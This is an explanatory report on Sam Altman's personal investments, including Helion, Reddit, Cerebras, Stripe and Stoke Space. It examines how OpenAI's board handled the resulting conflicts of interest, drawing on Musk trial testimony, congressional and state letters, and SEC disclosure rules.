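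For the few companies in which Altman has a lot of money, the board could also go beyond recusal from the vote. An independent director could run the negotiations, and the OpenAI team could report to that director and be barred from discussing the deal with Altman. Boards often set up similar special committees for large deals with insiders. This arrangement would address the vouching and much of the pressure on staff, although Altman would still know OpenAI's needs and budget from the rest of his work.

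## What has been disclosed about Altman's outside holdings

Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts to OpenAI's board. Outsiders cannot see the yearly disclosure forms, and the board did not promise any public disclosure in March 2024. Most of what the public knows about his investments comes from newspaper investigations, securities filings and Musk's lawsuit.

Directors need to know what Altman owns so that they can keep him out of decisions about it, and the public needs to know so that it can judge whether they did. Today's board may know more than the incomplete public record shows, but the board that fired him may well have known little about his holdings. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report that those directors had worried about how "little they knew" of his personal investments.

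### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund, which had been one of the old directors' grievances, was the first of Altman's outside interests to change after the reforms. The fund began at the end of 2021 with $175 million. According to NDTV, the money came from OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft, and none came from OpenAI itself.

Altman legally owned OpenAI's Startup Fund, had raised its money from outside limited partners and made its investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, in which a company invests its own money and owns the results. In a venture fund, limited partners supply the money and have little say in how it is invested, while a general partner picks the investments and usually takes a share of the profits.

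An SEC filing on 29 March 2024, three weeks after the board announced its reforms, showed that Altman no longer owned or controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, took control. The Decoder reported that the fund by then had more than $325 million in gross assets and that its investments included the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tool Cursor.

OpenAI called Altman's ownership of the fund, which had lasted more than two years, a "temporary arrangement" meant only to get the fund running quickly. Two years after that statement, Altman told the jury instead that putting any other executive in the position would have had bad tax consequences. Both reasons could be true, but the fund had raised its money in 2021 and speed no longer mattered by 2023, so the tax reason must explain most of the delay in replacing him.

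OpenAI also said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. Even if he had none, he still decided which startups received money from OpenAI's partners while he was investing in startups himself. It is not clear whether the fund ever backed a company in which he had a personal stake. OpenAI did not say whether the new conflict of interest policy prompted the transfer, though the timing makes that plausible.

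### What The Wall Street Journal found

Altman's other holdings are much larger. He built many of them while running Y Combinator, a programme that gives young companies money and advice in return for shares. He also invested his own money, including $100,000 in Uber in its early days, according to Fortune (2025).

In a 2024 investigation, The Wall Street Journal estimated that Altman controlled holdings worth at least $2.8 billion as of early that year. That estimate may include other people's money in his venture funds. According to Business Insider's summary of the investigation, Altman and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies, a number that came from Altman.

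The Journal also found that Altman had borrowed from JPMorgan, his longtime bank, to put hundreds of millions of dollars into private startups, and had pledged his startup shares as collateral. The loan affects his conflicts of interest because it lets him benefit sooner when the shares rise in value. Startup shares are hard to sell, so investors often wait years to benefit from a higher valuation, but Altman can borrow against his in the meantime. A fall in value could hurt him just as quickly, because banks generally ask for more collateral or some of their money back. The size and terms of the loan are not public, so it is hard to say how much pressure he is under.

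In April 2026 the Journal examined the overlap between Altman's investments and OpenAI's business. Its best-known finding concerned the fusion company Helion. It also reported that Altman had approached the rocket maker Stoke Space about a partnership with OpenAI while holding a previously unreported stake in Stoke through his family office, which manages his money, as GeekWire noted.

A further article appeared on 24 June 2026. Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese summary whose headline calls OpenAI Altman's private cash machine, said that the Journal had identified more than 80 of his companies, concentrated in computing, energy and medicine, and that at least ten in which he had invested heavily were working with OpenAI or in talks with it. The summary is openly hostile, so its numbers are more useful than its interpretation of them. The figures of 80 and 400 companies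 need not conflict, because the larger counts everything his funds had ever backed, while the smaller seems to cover only the companies the Journal could identify and chose to study. If so, the Journal could account for only about a fifth of his investments after two years of work on the subject.

### The exhibit of 12 May 2026

The most reliable public figures come from the Musk trial. On 12 May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that OpenAI had dealt with, which gave the fair market value of Altman's stake in each on 31 December 2025. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) named all nine and gave values for four.

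| Company | Business | Altman's stake at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion | Fusion power | About $1.65 billion |
| Stripe | Payments | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing medicine | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Social media | None (he had sold it) |
| Degree, which trades as Lattice | Software for managing staff | Not reported |
| Humane | AI devices | Not reported |
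| Software Applications | AI software | Not reported |
| Trialspark, now Formation Bio | AI for drug development | Not reported |

GeekWire reported $1.65 billion for Altman's Helion stake and Reuters reported $1.7 billion, a difference due to rounding. The four stakes with published values total about $2.54 billion, and Helion accounts for 65% of that.

Reuters also cited a Forbes estimate that Altman was worth $4 billion. If both figures are roughly right, more than 60% of his wealth was in companies that do business with OpenAI, even though most of the hundreds of startups he invested in may have no connection to it. The comparison is rough because Forbes estimated his net worth after debts and may have valued the same shares differently.

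The exhibit covers only companies that had already done business with OpenAI, so it leaves out Stoke Space, where talks had not led to a deal. It also gives values on a single date, so it can miss earlier conflicts. Altman's Reddit holdings were worth more than $600 million on the day Reddit went public in March 2024, two months before its data deal with OpenAI. He had sold them by the end of 2025, so the exhibit shows nothing for what may have been one of his largest conflicts when the deal was made.

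Unlike most of these figures, the $600 million for Altman's Reddit stake became public through SEC filings, where Reuters found it. A company that sells shares to the public must name its largest shareholders, but this requirement doesn't apply to most of Altman's other companies because they are private.

#### The different figures for Cerebras

Reports have valued Altman's stake in Cerebras at anywhere from $3.2 million to about $30 million because they use different share prices. They all describe the same 89,373 shares, which he began buying in 2017, according to Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO*. Cerebras went public on 14 May 2026, two days after Altman testified.

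| Date or event | Price per share | Value of Altman's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | About $36 | $3.2 million |
| Price in the public offering | $185 | $16.5 million |
| First trade on 14 May 2026 | $350 | $31.3 million |
| Close on 14 May 2026 | $311 | $27.8 million |

The exhibit does not give a share price for the end of 2025, but dividing $3.2 million by the number of shares gives just under $36 a share. Investors paid "just over $36" in a funding round earlier that year, according to The Information's *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI*, so the fair market value in the exhibit was probably the price from that round.

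OpenAI signed its multibillion-dollar agreement with Cerebras on December 24, 2025, a week before the valuation date. If the exhibit used the older price, the $3.2 million excludes any effect the agreement had on the share price. OpenAI was not responsible for the whole rise, because investors were bidding up chip companies generally that spring and Cerebras had other large customers, including Amazon.

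Even at the price of the first trade, Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth less than 1% of his estimated wealth. *The AI Trade Keeps on Giving* (Renbarger and Dotan, 2026) reported that Cerebras closed its first day of trading with a market value of $95 billion, which means that Altman owned about 0.03% of the company. The Cerebras contract is much more important to OpenAI than the shares are to Altman.

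#### Helion's new price

The dollar figure for Helion is much more out of date. On 4 June 2026 Helion raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, according to Helion (2026). The previous round had valued it at $5.4 billion. Altman's $1.65 billion stake was about 31% of that earlier valuation, which fits his testimony that he owned roughly a third.

If he kept all his shares and the new round diluted everyone equally, his stake would have been worth about $4.6 billion in June. Wallstreetcn's summary of the Journal's reporting puts it at no less than $4.1 billion. The Journal may have used a more cautious estimate of his share, or other new shares may have diluted it. Either figure exceeds both the total for all nine companies at the end of 2025 and Forbes's May estimate of everything he owned.

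These are paper values, and Altman could not necessarily sell a third of Helion at the price set in the June round. Helion has no revenue, so that price reflects a few investors' estimates of its future value. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is also a major investor in OpenAI, so it was not a complete outsider, though this does not make the price wrong.

### Brockman's linked interests

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, revealed in testimony on 4 May 2026 that Altman had given him a stake in Altman's family office in 2017. The stake was worth $10 million at the time, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026).

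Musk, who was on OpenAI's board until 2018, did know about the arrangement. Altman had mentioned it to Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Birchall emailed Musk that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam" as a result. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman with two question marks. When Molo pressed Brockman on whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

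In 2017 OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit with no shares to give anyone, so $10 million from a colleague could have mattered a lot to Brockman. It now looks trivial beside his stake in OpenAI, which he agreed was worth close to $30 billion. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and Brockman chaired the board that supervised him when it fired Altman in 2023. Khaleej Times does not report what the family office stake is worth now, and it is not clear whether the other directors knew about it.

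Brockman also owns shares in Helion and Cerebras, and he held the Cerebras shares at various times when OpenAI was discussing buying the chipmaker. Court filings put his Cerebras holding at 77,000 or 78,000 shares, worth about $24 million at the close of the first day of trading. *OpenAI President Greg Brockman confirms IPO exploration and $30B personal stake* (2026), from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, adds a $471 million holding in Stripe, where he used to work, and a stake in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. With Altman's $633 million, that would give the two men about $1.1 billion of Stripe.

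Brockman's stakes matter for recusal. If Altman stepped aside from a decision about Helion, Cerebras or Stripe, Brockman, as OpenAI's president, would be the obvious person to take his place, and he has a stake in all three. He also has a share in Altman's other investments through his stake in Altman's family office. A recusal rule that removed only Altman would leave these decisions with someone who has some of the same interests.

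Other early employees may have similar ties. Altman told the jury that he gave OpenAI $3.75 million when it started and then gave its early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Brockman's stake may be one of these gifts. The names of the other recipients and the companies are not public. The gifts were a generous way to help pay staff whom a charity could not reward with shares, but they may also have left some of OpenAI's senior people with an interest in Altman's investments.

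### Why it matters that Altman has no OpenAI shares

Altman earned about $66,000 from OpenAI in 2024 and owns no shares in it directly, but he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator. In September 2026 he called that interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* put the company's value at roughly $850 billion, so even a thousandth of 1% would be worth $8.5 million.

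Altman's lack of OpenAI shares once looked like a safeguard, because the founders worried that people who stood to profit would put money ahead of the mission. It also allowed him to vote under the 2019 conflict rule, which did not cover stakes in suppliers.

The boards of large listed companies usually restrict chief executives' large outside investments and pay them mostly in shares, so that they get richer only if the company does well. Altman's position is unusual in both respects. He would gain little directly if OpenAI's value doubled, but he could gain hundreds of millions of dollars if OpenAI's business made Helion more valuable.

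Giving Altman shares in OpenAI would only partly fix this conflict of interest. Suppose he owned 31% of Helion and 1% of OpenAI, and OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million. He would gain about $31 million through Helion and lose about $1 million through OpenAI. The overpayment would benefit him unless he owned at least as large a share of OpenAI as of Helion, so owning shares would not remove the need for him to recuse himself from individual contracts.

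Shares in OpenAI could still change his broader incentives. At an $850 billion valuation, 1% of the company would be worth $8.5 billion, more than three times the combined value of the four stakes with published values in the trial exhibit. He would then have much more to gain from spending his time on OpenAI's main business than from steering it towards companies he partly owns. But he would also gain from putting profit ahead of safety, which the founders were trying to prevent.

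Altman now regrets the choice. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, reported on an interview he gave to Vanity Fair, which was recorded in September 2026 and came out on 5 October. Altman said that going without equity had been a mistake, because most people do not think about the world that way, and called it "this big trust-destroying thing". He also said that he used to be very motivated by money but that there was nothing more he wanted to buy. (Vanity Fair told viewers that its parent company, Condé Nast, has a content deal with OpenAI.)

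His explanation is about how the decision looked to other people. It may be sincere, and someone who already has billions may not care much about another few hundred million. But he has kept investing, and has borrowed to do it, so his directors should not rely on his indifference. His remark about trust also leaves out one reason some people distrusted the arrangement, which was that he had large interests in companies that OpenAI did business with.

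### Who has asked for more

Members of both parties in Congress have asked OpenAI for its conflict-of-interest rules. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, asked for the new policy in August 2024. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, went further in a letter to Altman dated 8 May 2026.

Comer wrote that the committee was investigating whether startups and other companies use investments from nonprofits to inflate their valuations. He asked OpenAI to provide three things by 22 May:

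- a briefing from its chief legal officer, general counsel or another officer with oversight of the audit committee, on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts
- all documents and communications since 2015 about that audit committee
- all current and previous conflict of interest policies, procedures and guidance for directors and officers

The last request would be the most useful. The committee could compare the old and new policies to see what the board changed when it said it was strengthening the policy in March 2024, but it would not have to publish them. Comer's letter asked for a briefing from another officer, although The Decoder wrote that he had demanded that Altman testify. The letter requested voluntary cooperation and was not a subpoena.

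The reasoning in Comer's letter is weaker than its requests. He said the purpose was to stop people from diverting charitable donations to raise the value of companies in which an executive has a stake. But OpenAI's deals with Altman's companies go through its business, which got most of its money from investors and customers. An overpriced deal would harm the charity less directly, by reducing the value of the Foundation's 26% stake. Comer also cited news reports as indicating that the directors had asked Altman to step down because they knew so little about his investments. The Journal had described this as one contributing cause, and Toner and McCauley had many other complaints.

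According to *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, the committee posted the letter on its website on Monday 11 May, the day before Altman testified. On the day he testified, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to SEC chair Paul Atkins. Austin Knudsen of Montana led the group, and the others came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. Some early reports put the number at six.

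West Virginia Attorney General McCuskey and a coalition of attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to his office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They asked the SEC to apply especially strict scrutiny to OpenAI's filings and argued that complete disclosure was essential for investors.

Their best argument was about pensions. State pension funds put much of their money into funds that track a stock market index, and such a fund has to buy whatever is in the index. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) quotes the letter as saying the pension funds would be "forced buyers" if OpenAI joined the main indexes. Unlike an ordinary investor who distrusted Altman, they could not avoid the shares. The charge that Altman engaged in self-dealing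 is less well supported, since it draws on press reports and no court or regulator has found that he did.

The attorneys general also wanted the SEC to make sure the "apparent misconduct" did not persist after OpenAI went public. That goes beyond the agency's normal review of a share sale, in which staff check whether a company has told investors what they need to know. A company can sell shares despite serious conflicts if it describes them properly. The SEC declined to comment.

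OpenAI's main defence came in court, where board chair Bret Taylor called Altman "transparent" and emphasised that Altman had recused himself from the discussions about Helion. Taylor's account carries some weight because he has presumably seen more of Altman's disclosures than any critic. But he also helped to bring Altman back, and OpenAI has not published the documents containing the details that would support him. There is no sign that OpenAI has replied publicly to Comer's letter or that either request has led to a published finding.

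The SEC has also faced pressure from outside government. Catherine Bracy, whose coalition opposed OpenAI's restructuring, wrote in a commentary for Fortune (2026) that the agency had a clear responsibility to make investors aware of OpenAI's conflicts of interest. She argued that if shareholders' interests and the charity's duties came into legal conflict, the harm would fall mainly on ordinary investors, not on Altman or the Foundation's board.

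### What a public S-1 would reveal

OpenAI would have to publish a registration document, called an S-1, before a public share sale. Item 404 of Regulation S-K sets some of the document's required contents. Regulation S-K is the SEC's set of rules on what companies must tell investors outside their financial statements.

This rule sets the $120,000 threshold for reporting insiders' transactions and applies whenever a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest in one. Related persons include directors, executives, their close relatives and anyone who owns more than 5% of the company's voting shares. For each transaction, signed or proposed, the company has to give the person's name, their connection to the company, the value of the deal and the approximate value of their interest in it. Brockman is an executive, so OpenAI would have to apply the same test to his holdings.

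In an S-1, OpenAI would have to explain which kinds of deals its review policy covers, what standard the reviewers apply, who they are, whether the audit committee approves such deals, and whether the policy is in writing. It would also have to identify any reported transaction that the policy did not require anyone to review, or for which it did not follow the policy. This would be the first real public test of the March 2024 reforms. Investors can sue over serious falsehoods in an S-1, and directors can be personally liable, so the board would have good reason to check what Altman had told it.

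Under the rule, owning shares in the other company does not by itself give a person a material interest in a deal, as long as all the related persons together own less than 10% of that company. Altman's stake in Helion is well above that limit, while his stake in Cerebras is far below it, even with Brockman's shares added. Stripe would almost certainly be exempt too, because a $633 million stake would reach 10% only if the company were worth about $6.3 billion or less, and it is worth many times that. Retro Biosciences would not be exempt if it were worth less than about $2.6 billion, which seems likely for a young company of its kind.

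| Company | Would Item 404 probably cover OpenAI's deals with it? |
|---|---|
| Helion | Yes, because Altman owns about 30% |
| Retro Biosciences | Probably |
| Stripe | Probably not, because the stake is too small |
| Cerebras | Probably not on account of Altman's or Brockman's shares |

OpenAI could disclose the exempt deals anyway, and that might be wise because the trial has already made them public. It might have to disclose them if Altman had an interest beyond his shares, such as a personal agreement with the supplier.

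An S-1 would not list everything Altman owns. Item 404 applies to individual transactions, so it would not cover his stakes in the hundreds of companies that do no business with OpenAI, or in a startup that benefits from OpenAI's strategy without a contract. A separate rule requires companies to report when executives have pledged the company's own shares as collateral, but it would not apply to the startup shares that Altman has pledged to JPMorgan.

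OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 and had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The SEC allows confidential submission so that its staff can comment on the draft in private. A company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, and there is no sign that OpenAI has done so. By October Altman had ruled out a listing in 2026, and he told Vanity Fair that OpenAI was "not in a rush".

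Some of the draft has leaked. According to Wallstreetcn's summary of an article in The Information, 45% of OpenAI's spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to related parties, and $758 million of its revenue came from them. These figures are mostly not evidence about Altman, because big investors can be related parties too. The summary attributes much of the spending to Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and sells it computing power. It does not specify how much, if any, went to companies in which Altman has a stake.

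The timing of a share sale also affects how far back OpenAI would have to disclose related-party transactions. A company's first S-1 covers its last three financial years and the current one. If OpenAI publishes its S-1 in 2027, that would include 2024, when it made its agreements with Reddit and Helion. If it waits until 2028, the period would begin in January 2025, and OpenAI could leave out any 2024 deal that was no longer running.

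## OpenAI's dealings with companies Altman has invested in

A public S-1 filing would show OpenAI's larger deals with companies Altman has invested in. But in September 2026 Altman put plans to go public on hold, saying that OpenAI wanted to prioritise AI safety and alignment (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Until OpenAI publishes an S-1, outsiders have to rely on company announcements, testimony in Musk's lawsuit and newspaper reports, some of which come from unnamed sources.

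### Reddit, May 2024

OpenAI and Reddit announced a partnership on 16 May 2024, less than ten weeks after the board announced its reforms. OpenAI got access to Reddit's Data API, which gives software Reddit's posts in real time, for use in ChatGPT and new products. Reddit could build features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI agreed to become an advertising partner. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, cited an estimate that Reddit could earn $50 million to $60 million a year from the deal. At that rate, Reddit would take three to four years to earn $200 million, the amount Musk's lawyer asked about in court.

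Altman had known Reddit's founders since they were in Y Combinator's first group of startups, and he was briefly Reddit's interim chief executive in 2014. *Sam Altman is set to be one of the biggest winners* (Robison, 2024) reported that he was Reddit's third-largest shareholder, with 8.7%, before it listed its shares. That was more than double the stake of Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, according to Fortune (2024). Venture funds affiliated with Altman held some of his 8.7%, so other people would have received part of any gain.

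Altman's Reddit holding gained far more from the announcement than from OpenAI's payments. The Wall Street Journal's *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI’s Sam Altman Rich* put the holding at 7.6% of Reddit and its gain from the deal at $69 million, which raised its value to $754 million. By comparison, 7.6% of a $200 million contract is about $15 million. The gain was closer to $90 million if Reddit's shares rose by 13%, as Knowledge at Wharton reported.

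By Altman's account, the deal came out of mediation under the threat of legal action, so OpenAI was presumably choosing between an agreement and a court fight. A higher price would have made little difference to Altman, because his holding's share of each extra $10 million was only about $760,000. But almost any agreement stood to raise the value of his holding by tens of millions of dollars. That gave him a reason to prefer a settlement, even if he did not intend for OpenAI to overpay.

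OpenAI had good reasons of its own to agree to the Reddit deal, which fitted a strategy it was also following with companies in which Altman had no known stake. It had already signed content deals with the Financial Times in April and the publisher Dotdash Meredith earlier in May, according to Fortune (2024), and neither company is among the nine in the trial exhibit.

At the end of its announcement of the Reddit partnership, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that Altman was a Reddit shareholder. It added that the partnership was "led by OpenAI's COO", Brad Lightcap, "and approved by its independent Board of Directors". Altman had rejoined the board in March, so not every director was independent. OpenAI probably meant that the independent directors had approved the deal, which is how Fortune reported it. OpenAI did not give the size of Altman's stake, but it was in Reddit's SEC filings.

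OpenAI also did not mention that Altman had taken part in the negotiations. That emerged two years later, when Molo accused him of an "obvious conflict" in leading them. Altman said the board had asked him to take part. According to Reuters, he told the court, "We decided that the board would approve any final terms," and said other people had been in the room with him. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

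Both accounts can be true, since Lightcap could have led the talks with Altman's help. But anyone reading the announcement would have assumed Altman had stayed out of the talks. Calling his role a recusal is also odd, because he stepped aside only from approving the terms he had helped negotiate. When he described his recusal from Helion's dealings with OpenAI in March 2026, he said it covered the negotiations.

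The new board followed part of the standard procedure. The directors knew about Altman's financial interest in Reddit, decided in advance who would approve the terms and disclosed the conflict publicly on the day of the deal. It is less clear whether they compared Reddit's price with the price of similar data. Asking Altman to negotiate was the weak point, because directors who see only the final terms cannot easily tell whether a tougher negotiator would have got better ones.

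### Helion before 2025

Helion is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, which no company has yet shown to be commercially viable. Altman testified that he was friends with its founders and first invested in 2015. He became chairman that year, shortly after recruiting Helion into Y Combinator, and in 2021 he invested $375 million in its $500 million funding round, according to GeekWire. He later said he "took all my liquid net worth and put it into" Helion and Retro Biosciences.

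In late 2022, when Altman was a director of both OpenAI and Helion, he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. The proposal stood out from the other deals the board had considered. Zilis, who was on OpenAI's board at the time, remembered it as a large energy supply agreement. She told the jury that it was "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology", according to Local News Matters.

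Zilis also testified that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests to the board and did not vote on approval. Her ties to Musk are a reason to be careful with her criticisms of Altman, but this testimony helps him. The old directors knew about his stake in Helion, though they may have known little about his other investments.

OpenAI first signed an agreement with Helion in 2024, two years after the 2022 proposal. The agreement would let OpenAI buy energy if Helion's technology works, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. Wallstreetcn described the agreement as non-binding. Altman called it "a way for us to have the opportunity" to buy power later.

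Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign the agreement. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2024, well before the trial, that he had recused himself from the talks, which gives his account some support. It is not public who negotiated for OpenAI, which directors approved the agreement or whether they compared it with other sources of power.

Altman's advocacy in 2022 may still have influenced OpenAI's staff, but it probably had less effect on the directors. Of the seven people on the board after March 2024, only Altman and D'Angelo had been directors when Altman first made the proposal.

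### The proposal to invest $500 million

Altman later asked OpenAI to invest in Helion. According to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report, summarised in Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), Helion had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough and was running low on cash. It was expected to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI supply roughly half. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion.

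Nobody has published the exact date of the proposal. It must have come after January 2025, when Helion's previous funding round valued the company at $5.4 billion, and before the Journal's report in mid-April 2026. Business Today called the internal discussions "recent", so late 2025 or early 2026 is most likely. If so, Altman was probably still Helion's chairman when he asked OpenAI to invest in it.

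Altman had recused himself from formal decisions about Helion, but his push for the investment made some OpenAI employees uneasy. Staff who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology was viable. Some avoided an internal channel the company had set up to discuss the deal because they feared their messages could become evidence in a lawsuit. Directors depend on staff for criticism of a proposal, so if employees are reluctant to put their doubts in writing, the directors may see a more favourable case than the staff would make in private.

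OpenAI declined to invest. Wallstreetcn attributed the refusal to strong protests inside the company, while Business Today described staff only as uneasy and sceptical. OpenAI has not explained who turned the proposal down or why.

#### What the investment would have been worth to Altman

Altman confirmed in court that he owned a third of Helion, a stake worth $1.8 billion at the January 2025 valuation. The figure in the trial exhibit implies a stake of about 30.6%.

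If the $35 billion valuation included the $1 billion of new money, existing shareholders would have owned $34 billion of Helion. Altman's holding would have been worth about $11.3 billion if he owned a third of that, or about $10.4 billion with the 30.6% stake.

| Funding round | Helion's value without the new money | A one-third stake | A 30.6% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, at $5.4 billion (stake after the round) | Not needed | $1.8 billion | $1.65 billion |
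| Proposed round, at $35 billion | $34 billion | $11.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| June 2026 round, at $15.5 billion | $15.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $4.6 billion |

This calculation assumes that Altman neither bought nor sold shares and that Helion issued no others. It also treats every share as equally valuable, although investors in a new round often get extra rights that make their shares worth more than older ones. If the $35 billion did not include the new money, a one-third stake would have been worth about $11.7 billion.

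On any of these assumptions, a $500 million investment by OpenAI would have helped raise the paper value of Altman's stake by more than $8 billion. Even a paper gain could have been useful to him, because he borrows against his startup shares.

OpenAI would have received about 1.4% of Helion for its $500 million. When Helion did raise money in June 2026, it was valued at $15.5 billion, including the new money. If the number of existing shares had not changed, OpenAI's stake would have been worth about $220 million at the price investors paid in June.

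The June price is an imperfect test of the earlier one, because OpenAI's refusal may have made other investors more cautious, and Helion might have been worth more with OpenAI as a shareholder and $1 billion in cash. But Business Today described Thrive Capital, which led the June round, as closely associated with Altman, so Thrive had no obvious reason to undervalue his company. The comparison suggests that OpenAI was right to refuse, at least at $35 billion.

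#### SoftBank's money

Altman also asked SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, to back Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, an existing backer, also joined Helion's June 2026 round, according to *Nuclear startup Helion hits $15.5 billion valuation in latest funding round* (Mathur, 2026).

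A rule about OpenAI's contracts could easily miss this kind of conflict, because OpenAI was not a party to SoftBank's investment in Helion. But SoftBank wanted a good deal from OpenAI while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted SoftBank to invest in Helion. Altman could have been tempted to give SoftBank better terms, or SoftBank could have felt that refusing him would be unwise. There is no public evidence that either happened, and SoftBank may simply have liked Helion. Still, OpenAI's independent directors would have needed to know about Altman's request before they approved SoftBank's investment in OpenAI.

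### The Helion agreement of March 2026

Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. He wrote in a post, quoted in Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*, that he would still have a financial interest and would "still be recused from negotiations". OpenAI and Helion signed their second agreement that month.

It was probably the deal Business Today described, which gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, about as much as 25 Hoover Dams produce. Axios had reported in March that the two companies were discussing the same amount, including 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that OpenAI would initially get 12.5% of Helion's output.

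These quantities are far beyond anything Helion has built. If 5 gigawatts were 12.5% of its 2030 output, it would be producing 40 gigawatts, 80 times the capacity of the 500-megawatt plant it agreed to develop with the steelmaker Nucor. Its first commercial plant is still under construction in Washington state, and it has promised to supply Microsoft from 2028. By September 2026 Helion was hedging on when it would sell fusion electricity, according to *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026).

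OpenAI can reasonably defend the agreement as a cheap option, since it needs huge amounts of power and a right to buy costs little if Helion never delivers. But Helion benefits before it delivers anything. According to Business Today, it has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. The contract can therefore raise the value of Altman's shares even if OpenAI never buys any electricity, so his testimony that OpenAI has bought none offers limited reassurance.

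Altman's recusal looks stronger here than it did with Reddit. He was no longer on Helion's board, publicly committed to staying out of negotiations, and testified two months later that he did not know the details. Helion's spokesperson also said Altman had recused himself. It is unclear whether independent directors approved the agreement and whether they had a fair estimate of how much the announcement would be worth to Helion.

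Investors have kept backing Helion, which added $35 million to its funding round in September, bringing the total to $500 million (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*). It is hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from Helion's engineering and how much from its contract with OpenAI.

### Cerebras

OpenAI's contract with Cerebras is its largest known deal with a company Altman has invested in, but his stake is small. It was worth about $28 million after Cerebras went public in May 2026, and Brockman's was slightly smaller.

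Reuters put OpenAI's deal with Cerebras at $10 billion. Claw Times, a news site that summarised Cerebras's April 2026 S-1 filing, reported that OpenAI would spend more than $20 billion over three years. The larger figure probably reflects a later version of the contract. Cerebras is to supply 250 megawatts of computing power a year from 2026 to 2028, and OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030. The deal also includes a $1 billion loan to pay for data centres.

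Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants (rights to buy shares on set terms) for up to 33.4 million non-voting shares. OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys enough from Cerebras. Just before the listing, Weinberg estimated in *OpenAI Is Making Billions Just by Promising to Buy From Suppliers* that OpenAI's windfall could eventually top $5 billion.

The Cerebras warrants give OpenAI a share of the value that its own contract creates, which it does not appear to have received from Helion or Reddit. If the warrants vest in full, OpenAI could own more than 370 times as many Cerebras shares as Altman, so almost any rise in the share price would benefit OpenAI far more than him. The warrants do not show that OpenAI got a good price for its computing power, but they make it much harder to argue that the deal was meant to benefit Altman.

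Molo questioned Altman about Cerebras in court, but it is unclear from press accounts of the testimony who first proposed the Cerebras contract, who negotiated it, or whether Altman and Brockman both stepped aside. Altman's general defence was that he disclosed his conflicts and recused himself as appropriate. Because less than 1% of his wealth was at stake, even a weak procedure would probably have done little harm.

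### Stoke Space

Altman contacted Stoke Space, a company building a reusable rocket, in the summer of 2025. According to Goel's *Did Altman eye a SpaceX rival?*, one proposal was for OpenAI to make a series of investments, possibly costing billions of dollars, that would eventually give it control. Business Today reported that Altman had also suggested buying the company outright. The pitch included building data centres in space, where they could run on solar power.

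Business Today reported that Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through their family office, Hydrazine, while GeekWire described Altman himself as an investor. The difference should not matter much, since conflict-of-interest policies usually cover a spouse's interests too. The size of the stake is not public.

The talks were inactive by the time the first reports appeared in December 2025. Goel's article mentioned that Y Combinator had invested in Stoke but not that Altman's family had. The family's stake became public only in April 2026. By then Altman had called data centres in space "ridiculous" at a summit in New Delhi, which surprised some people who had taken part in the talks.

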